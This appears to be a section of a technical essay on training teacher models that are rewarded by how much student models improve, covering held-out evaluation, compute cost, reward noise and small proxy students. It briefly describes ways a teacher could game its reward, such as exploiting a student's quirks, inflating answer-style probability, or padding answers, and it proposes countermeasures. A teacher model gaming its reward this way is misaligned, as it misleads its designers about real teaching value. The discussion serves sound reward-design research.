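The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and people found the solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. This is another reason to include students unlike the teacher when testing it.

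### How a held-out set gets used up

Held-out students stay informative only if nobody uses them to make decisions. Suppose a designer trains eight equally good versions of a teacher, tests each on the same held-out types and keeps the one that scores highest. SHERPA's accuracy on held-out types varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The highest of eight such scores will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so it will overstate the teacher's accuracy by about 3.7 points. With a hundred versions, the overstatement grows to about 6.5 points.

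Xu and colleagues did something close to this when they compared eight of their own designs on the same three held-out types. The eight included teachers trained with only one type of student and variants of the reward. Such comparisons help readers understand a method, but the varied teacher's 5-point lead over the best single-type teacher is not much larger than the difference chance could produce among eight equally good designs.

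Retraining the winner with new seeds and testing it on new problems removes some of this luck, but it may still have won because something about it suits those particular held-out students. In that case they have become training students in a weak sense, because the designer's choices pass information about them to the teacher even though they never contributed to its reward.

The damage grows when the designer looks at the results for individual held-out students. Someone who sees that the one-step student hardly gained might add a similar student to the training pool. This may well improve the teacher, but the one-step student no longer tests how the teacher handles unfamiliar preferences. An automatic search for the settings with the highest held-out score is worse still, because it optimizes for the held-out students directly and can make far more comparisons than a person would.

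The designer can ration held-out students by dividing them into two groups. The first is used freely during development to choose between schemes, and the designer should expect its results to become too optimistic. The second is reserved until a teacher is ready for use. With eight held-out types, for instance, the designer could use four for development and reserve four, then test each teacher intended for release on one or two reserved types not yet used. Both groups need types that differ in the ways that matter. If the reserved types all closely resemble the development types, tests on them will repeat the same mistakes.

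The designer can also limit how much each sealed test reveals by having someone else run it and report only whether the excess gap and the improvement on held-out students met limits set in advance, rather than the scores themselves. A failed test will still influence the next version, so the sealed types used in it should move to the development group. A log of every test, including the failures, lets readers judge how heavily the designer relied on each type.

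New kinds of student become available as companies release more models with downloadable weights. A model released after the teacher finished training is especially useful, since it can't have influenced any decision about the teacher. The designer still has to run the earlier checks for shared lineage and similar responses.

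## What the students cost, and how noisy the reward becomes

A held-out student costs compute once, when the designer tests the finished teacher. A student in the training pool costs compute in every round, several times over, because the teacher writes several candidate outputs and each one needs a score. The total is

cost = rounds × candidate outputs × students × (training + testing)

where "students" is the number that learn from each candidate, and the bracket holds the cost of training and testing one of them.

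SOAR makes a convenient example. Sundaram and colleagues ran 200 rounds with four candidate sets of problems per round and four students per set. Let the unit of cost be the compute a student needs to write one answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and writing takes about two, so updating a student on an answer costs three more units. Each student trains for ten steps on eight problems at a time. Suppose it makes 32 attempts at each problem, the number Sundaram and colleagues use when they train directly on the hard problems. It then writes and learns from 2,560 answers, at four units each, and takes a test of 64 problems:

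200 × 4 × 4 × (10,240 + 64) ≈ 33 million units

Training the students makes up over 99% of this total, so doubling the number of students nearly doubles it. The teacher's own work is only 256 problems a round. The reimplementation of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds. At that rate, 200 rounds would take about 1,090 GPU-hours, or about 2,700 with 2.5 times as many students.

Sundaram and colleagues name this cost as their method's main limitation. They also checked whether the compute would do as much good elsewhere. Giving direct training on the hard problems four times as many attempts raised the share of unseen problems solved within 32 tries by 2.8 percentage points, while adding the teacher's problems raised it by 9.3. (A full SOAR run probably uses far more than four times the compute of direct training, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the direct method.)

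### More students or longer tests

The reward is an average over a few students and a few test problems, and luck enters through both. Students differ in how much they gain from the same lesson, with variance σ_b² (b for "between students"). Each student's measured gain also depends on which problems the test contains and on slips in answering them, with variance σ_w² per problem (w for "within a student"). With n students and m test problems each,

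variance of the average gain = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

A longer test shrinks only the second term. An extra student shrinks both, but needs a training run. If training a student costs c_s and one test problem costs c_e, scoring one candidate costs n(c_s + m·c_e). A budget B therefore buys n = B/(c_s + m·c_e) students, and the variance becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_s + m·c_e)/B

Multiplied out, this has only two terms that depend on m. One, σ_b²·c_e·m, grows with m, and the other, σ_w²·c_s/m, shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

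m = √[(c_s/c_e)(σ_w²/σ_b²)]

The budget has dropped out. A designer with more money should buy more students and leave the length of the test alone.

If σ_b² = 4, σ_w² = 100, c_s = 100 and c_e = 1, the best m is √(100 × 25) = 50. Each student then uses 150 units, so a budget of 1,500 units covers ten students. The table compares this allocation with others that use the same budget.

| Students | Test problems each | Variance from students | Variance from testing | Standard error, in points |
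|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 2.02 |

Halving or doubling the best m raises the standard error by only about 5%, so rough estimates of the two variances from a small pilot are good enough. The designer trains ten students on one lesson, tests each on 100 problems, and computes the variance of their ten average gains, which estimates σ_b² + σ_w²/100. If that variance is 5, and the variation within each student's test gives σ_w² = 100, then σ_b² is 4.

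These variances depend heavily on the kind of test. A question marked right or wrong, which students answer correctly half the time, has a variance of 2,500 in squared percentage points. With the other figures unchanged, this raises the best m from 50 to 250. In SOAR, training a student takes over 10,000 times as much compute as one test answer, so the best m would be about 100 even if the two variances were equal, and about 500 if σ_w² were 25 times σ_b². SOAR uses 64, so one extra correct answer raises a student's score by 1.6 points, and an average gain of 1 point triggers a promotion. By the estimate above, testing each student on 500 problems would add about 4% to the total compute and cut the testing variance nearly eightfold, provided the designer has that many problems.

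Further attempts at the same problem reduce the noise less, because they average out slips but not the luck of which problems the test contains. They are useful when the designer needs the pass rate of one particular problem. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite coding problems according to how often a student solved them, making a problem easier if the student never did. They used 32 attempts per problem because pass rates from eight were too noisy. A problem that the student solves one time in ten will look impossible 43% of the time after eight attempts and 3% of the time after 32.

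The formula also assumes that students are independent draws from the intended population, which related students are not.

### Same students within a round, new ones in the next

An update to the teacher depends on how the candidates in a round compare. SOAR's learning rule, for instance, scores each set of problems against the average of the other sets in that round. If each candidate teaches different students, one can score higher just because it happened to get fast learners. Suppose student X would gain 17 points from lesson 1 and 15 from lesson 2, while student Y would gain 7 and 5. If Y gets lesson 1 and X gets lesson 2, the gains are 7 and 15, and the update favors lesson 2, even though lesson 1 is better for both students. If one copy of X gets lesson 1 and another gets lesson 2, the gains are 17 and 15, and the update favors lesson 1.

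Students can differ greatly in how much they gain from feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested all 169 student-teacher pairings of 13 open-weight language models on each of four benchmarks. The student attempted a problem up to ten times, and the teacher commented after each failure. Depending on the benchmark, the student's identity explained between 77% and 96.5% of the variation in gains, and the teacher's identity between 1.3% and 12.4%.

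Suppose students account for 90% of the variation, teachers for 5%, and everything else for 5%. If the total variance is 100, comparing two teachers using a different student for each has a noise variance of 2 × (90 + 5) = 190. Using the same student for both reduces it to 2 × 5 = 10, so one shared student is as informative as 19 separate pairs. These models ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, so a pool of similar students would benefit less, but sharing takes no extra compute. The candidates should also share the test problems and, as far as possible, the students' training recipes and random seeds. SOAR uses one set of 64 test problems and one baseline score for all the candidates in a round.

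Sharing also changes the best length of the test. When two lessons are compared, σ_b² is the variation across students in the difference between their gains from the two lessons. This is usually smaller than the variation in the gains themselves. If σ_b² falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the best m doubles to 100.

When candidates share students, subtracting their scores cancels each student's general tendency to learn fast or slowly, but not the points that one lesson gets from a trick that exploits a student's quirks. The trick may even stand out more clearly because there is less noise, and it will keep winning for as long as that student is reused. All candidates in a round should therefore face the same students, and the next round should use different ones.

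### One student per round

The most direct way to save compute is to train only one student on each candidate, as Such and colleagues did with their image generator. In the example, a single student tested on 50 problems gives a standard error of 2.4 points, against 0.77 for ten students. But ten rounds with one student use the same compute as one round with ten, and if the teacher's updates are small, the noise averages out over the rounds. Much of the noise also cancels when the candidates are compared, because they share the student.

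With only one student per candidate, the designer can't compute a median, minimum or spread. That leaves only the mean, with no disagreement between students to log as a warning. An unusual student can also change the teacher a lot in one step, which is a reason to make the teacher's updates smaller. Two or three students per candidate would give at least a rough measure of disagreement.

### Small stand-in students

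Such and colleagues also used small networks as students, because they found that training the generator on the complex networks from their search was possible but prohibitively slow. Training it on the small networks took eight hours on one GPU, and the generated images still helped to rank the complex ones.

For language models, the best evidence on whether small models can stand in for larger ones comes from work on choosing pretraining data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections with three random seeds, using about 820,000 GPU-hours. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. With 150-million-parameter models, this was true about 80% of the time, compared with 50%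 for guessing.

Those small models needed only about 2% of the compute because each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which made compute grow with the square of model size. A student pool saves less compute because the lesson is the same length for every student. A student with a seventh of the parameters needs about a seventh of the compute.

How the designer scores a small student matters as much as its size. Small models get many benchmark questions wrong whatever they trained on, so their accuracy is a poor measure of the data. Magnusson and colleagues found the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer more informative. With this measure, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to predict more than 80% of the comparisons on benchmarks that included general knowledge and coding. For the two coding benchmarks, accuracy was almost useless at small scale. For two mathematics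 benchmarks, predictions stayed close to guessing with either measure, so tiny students may provide a poor reward for training a maths teacher.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports the same problem with small models' accuracy. It also reports that their loss on generic text correlates poorly with later performance, so switching to that loss would not solve the problem.

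Magnusson and colleagues explain why some predictions are good and others bad by comparing the spread between models trained on different data with the noise between runs that differ only in seed. A comparison of datasets works when the spread is large relative to the noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some collections, which is the σ_b used in the example above. The choice of success measure can widen the spread or reduce the noise, so a designer could try several measures on the pilot data and keep the one that best separates good lessons from bad.

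However, the probability of the correct answer has a weakness as a reward, because it also rises when a student merely becomes familiar with the style of the answers and gives more probability to wrong ones too. A teacher could therefore earn reward without helping students tell right from wrong. Subtracting the probability of wrong answers would prevent this, but measures that do so predicted worse at small scales for half of the ten benchmarks. One compromise is to reward the probability of the correct answer and periodically check that larger students' accuracy is also rising.

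The small students' training settings matter too. In *DataDecide*, every model of a given size used the same settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), a project of more than 20,000 training runs, found that rankings from small models were unreliable at standard learning rates. When the learning rate fell below 0.0001, the small models' rankings of data correlated with the large models' at above 0.92 for all three architectures tried. Such low rates are hard to use with ten-step lessons, because the student barely changes and its gain may be lost in the testing noise. Scoring by probability helps because even small changes in the student affect the score.

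A more basic reason to discount the 80% figure is that nobody had optimized those 25 collections of text against the 150-million-parameter models. A teacher rewarded through small students searches for whatever raises their scores, including things that do nothing for large students. The errors in the remaining 20% of comparisons are also partly systematic. Magnusson and colleagues observed that the curves for different collections often cross as models grow, so averaging over more small students won't reveal that a lesson will lose its advantage in larger ones.

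### Students that read the lesson

A frozen student needs no training, so c_s falls to the compute needed for a conversation. If a conversation takes as much compute as ten test answers, the best m in the example is √(10 × 25), or about 16, and most of the budget goes into more students. Macina and colleagues used a single frozen student and name training with several different ones as the next step, which takes the least compute when the students are frozen.

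Conversations can also be shorter. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the first attempt after feedback brought 31% to 58% of the total gain from ten attempts, and the first five brought 71% to 87%. Stopping after five attempts therefore loses 13% to 29% of the gain, mostly on the hard problems that take longest.

Much of that gain did not come from teaching. When Cupiał and colleagues let students try again without feedback, their scores rose by 20.7 points on olympiad mathematics, compared with 36.9 points with the best teacher for each student. On the other three benchmarks, retrying gave 43% to 51% of the gain with the best teacher. Xu and colleagues use a reward that subtracts the score of a student who had no conversation, so the teacher gets credit for the extra attempts. A teacher could then earn some reward just by prompting the student to try again. To correct for this, the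 designer can instead subtract the score of a student that gets the same number of attempts with a fixed message such as "check your work". The designer can compute this baseline once for each student and problem and then reuse it.

Frozen students can't replace trained ones for a teacher that writes training data, because a text can be clear to read but useless to train on. SOAR's mostly incorrect problems suggest that a text can also be useful to train on even when it reads poorly.

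### Shorter training runs

Shorter training runs also save compute, but they favor lessons that help quickly, such as a reminder about answer format, over lessons that take longer to help.

Thrush and colleagues compared training lengths on the task of hiding a picture of 67 in GPT-2's weights. They rewarded teachers for the student's state after 1, 8 or 96 training steps, and ran 3,840, 480 or 40 rounds respectively so that each teacher wrote the same number of examples. Then they tested every teacher with a student that trained for 96 steps. Rewarding the teacher after 96 steps produced the only perfect picture, but length was only weakly related to success. When the goal was instead to shrink a weight matrix, the teacher rewarded after one step stopped improving early.

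Training the student for longer doesn't always help when the reward comes from differentiating through that training. *NoiseRater* (2026) uses this kind of reward to learn which random noise is most useful for training an image generator. Each additional training step for the inner model added about 3 GPU-hours to a run of 2,000 updates and increased memory use. With seven steps, the signal became so erratic that the rater failed to learn a useful ranking, although the experimenters hadn't readjusted its learning rate. A reward based only on test scores avoids this problem, and longer runs require only more compute.

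A designer who has to reduce compute can train a larger student for less time or a smaller one to the end. *DataDecide* found that partly trained models predicted as well as fully trained ones that had used the same compute. That result concerns pretraining from random weights, but it gives no reason to prefer smaller students to shorter runs.

### Credit without a test for every lesson

Thrush and colleagues estimate that if they gave one reward to a whole set of examples, as SOAR does, their tasks could take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning on language models. They instead reward each example separately, which gives them tens of thousands of rewards from one student.

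This requires access to the student's weights and a score that changes smoothly with them, which rules out counting right answers. It's also sensitive to how the student is trained. When Thrush and colleagues calculated the credit for a student trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimizer most language models use, the teachers failed, and in one check they failed even when the final student was trained with Adam. The bigger drawback is weaker protection against gaming, because a reward calculated from one student's weights gives the teacher detailed information about how to exploit them. A designer who uses this method should use some of the saved compute to change the student every round.

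Other schemes compute the reward without training the student. In *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a question-writing model has the teacher's role. A frozen student answers each new question, and a stronger model then shows which words it would have preferred at each point. The question earns reward where the two disagree and the stronger model's choices are among the student's own likely candidates. After training on the resulting questions, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 46.2% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 41.1% after training on questions from an untrained writer and 25.7% before any training.

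The score used by Sun and colleagues is what they call a surrogate for learning value. Sun and colleagues added penalties for long answers and for near-duplicate questions, because the writer could otherwise use either to raise its reward. The frozen student also makes the score specific to one pair of models.

Sundaram and colleagues tested such a shortcut by training some teachers to write problems of moderate difficulty for the student, a common substitute for rewarding measured improvement. Students learned little or nothing from the problems of one of the three such teachers, as measured on all three test collections. These teachers' problems also became repetitive. The estimated number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 problems was 35 for the untrained teacher, 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for real improvement, and 11 for those rewarded for moderate difficulty.

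A designer also can't save money by judging a teacher on how well it solves problems itself. Cupiał and colleagues found that in 29% to 41% of comparisons, the model that solved fewer problems was the better teacher for a given student. SOAR's trained teacher solved no more of the hard problems than the model it started from.

### One teacher for many students

If a teacher made for one student works badly with others, a designer with several students could train a separate teacher for each. *Generalizing Teacher Networks for Effective Knowledge Distillation Across Student Architectures* (Binici, Wu and Mitra, 2024) compares this with training one general teacher. Its teachers are image classifiers whose predictions a smaller student learns to imitate. During training, the method attaches parts of a student network to the teacher, and the teacher learns to make predictions that those parts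 can match. The teacher therefore adapts to students, although it isn't rewarded for their test scores.

For the general teacher, Binici and colleagues built one large network in which each student in the pool is a path, and used a different path at each training step. Students that have a block in common share its weights, which avoids most of the computation needed to train them separately. The general teacher took slightly less time than three specialised ones, so it saves time when there are three or more students. The table gives the accuracy of four students on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

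| Student | Ordinary teacher | Teacher specialised for this student | General teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 77.8 |

The general teacher also did better for four students on a second set of images, with an average lead of 0.4 points over all eight cases. Specialised teachers occasionally left other students slightly worse off than an ordinary teacher did, and the one made for student 2 helped student 4 more than student 2. The specialised teachers had apparently learned little that was specific to their own student, so the general teacher lost little by not specialising. The differences are small, and the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar types of student, because all the students came from the general teacher's pool and had similar layers. Less similar students could also stop the teacher from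 learning, as they did in some attempts to distill images.

When students need different things, a teacher scores lower if it has to suit all of them at once. Suppose half the students need fractions and half need decimals, and a lesson is worth 10 points on the right topic and 2 on the wrong one. Without information about which student it has, the teacher can average at most 6, whatever mixture it chooses. If it is given a few of the student's answers before writing the lesson, it can reach 10. But those answers may also let it identify the student and choose a trick that works on that student, so they should reveal what the student gets wrong and as little else as possible.

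The results of Cupiał and colleagues put a rough limit on how much matching teachers to students could add in their setting. Student identity explained at least 77% of the variation in gains, so the choice of teacher, the match between teacher and student, and chance together accounted for at most 23%. But gains varied so much that even a small share of the variation can amount to several points for a particular student.

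The choice of students also depends on which models the teacher is for. If a company wants to improve only one model and will never use the lessons on another, anything that reliably raises that model's real ability counts as teaching. Making the teacher suit other models would then waste compute and lower the reward. The designer would do better to vary that model's training seeds and recipes and use the remaining compute for broader tests. If the teacher is for many models, the designer can still tailor it at the end with a short extra run for each important student, then compare each tailored version with the general one on fresh problems.

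### A staged budget

The savings combine well if low-compute students supply the reward and high-compute ones check it. In a scheme of SOAR's size, a full-size student might use 10 units of compute per lesson and a student a tenth as large might use 1. Using four full-size students throughout would then take 200 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 32,000 units. The plan below takes about a fifth of that.

| Stage | Work | Units |
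|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 varied sets of lessons, two small and two full-size students each | 660 |
| Training | 200 rounds, four candidates, three small students each | 2,400 |
| Checkpoints | Every 20 rounds, four sets of lessons, five full-size students each; the untrained teacher once | 2,200 |
| Final test | Trained and untrained teachers, eight sets each, five held-out students | 800 |
| Total | | 6,060 |

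The pilot estimates σ_b² and σ_w² and shows how often small and full-size students agree on which of two sets is better. If they agree on little more than half the pairs, the small students are too small or the measure is too noisy, and the designer should change one or the other before training starts. Each training round draws new small students from several families, with new seeds and recipes, and uses the same students for all four candidates.

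At a checkpoint, the designer compares how much the small students' gain and the full-size students' gain have grown since the last checkpoint. If the small students' gain has risen and the full-size students' gain hasn't, and the difference is larger than the pilot's noise would explain, the teacher is learning something that works only on small students. Training should then go back to the last good checkpoint and continue with larger students. Because the students used at checkpoints influence these decisions, they can't also be the held-out students in the final test.

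If the checkpoints look good, full-size students can supply the reward for the last 20 rounds, so that the teacher can adjust to the ways they differ from the small students. Using four full-size students per candidate brings the total to about 9,000 units, still less than a third of the original.
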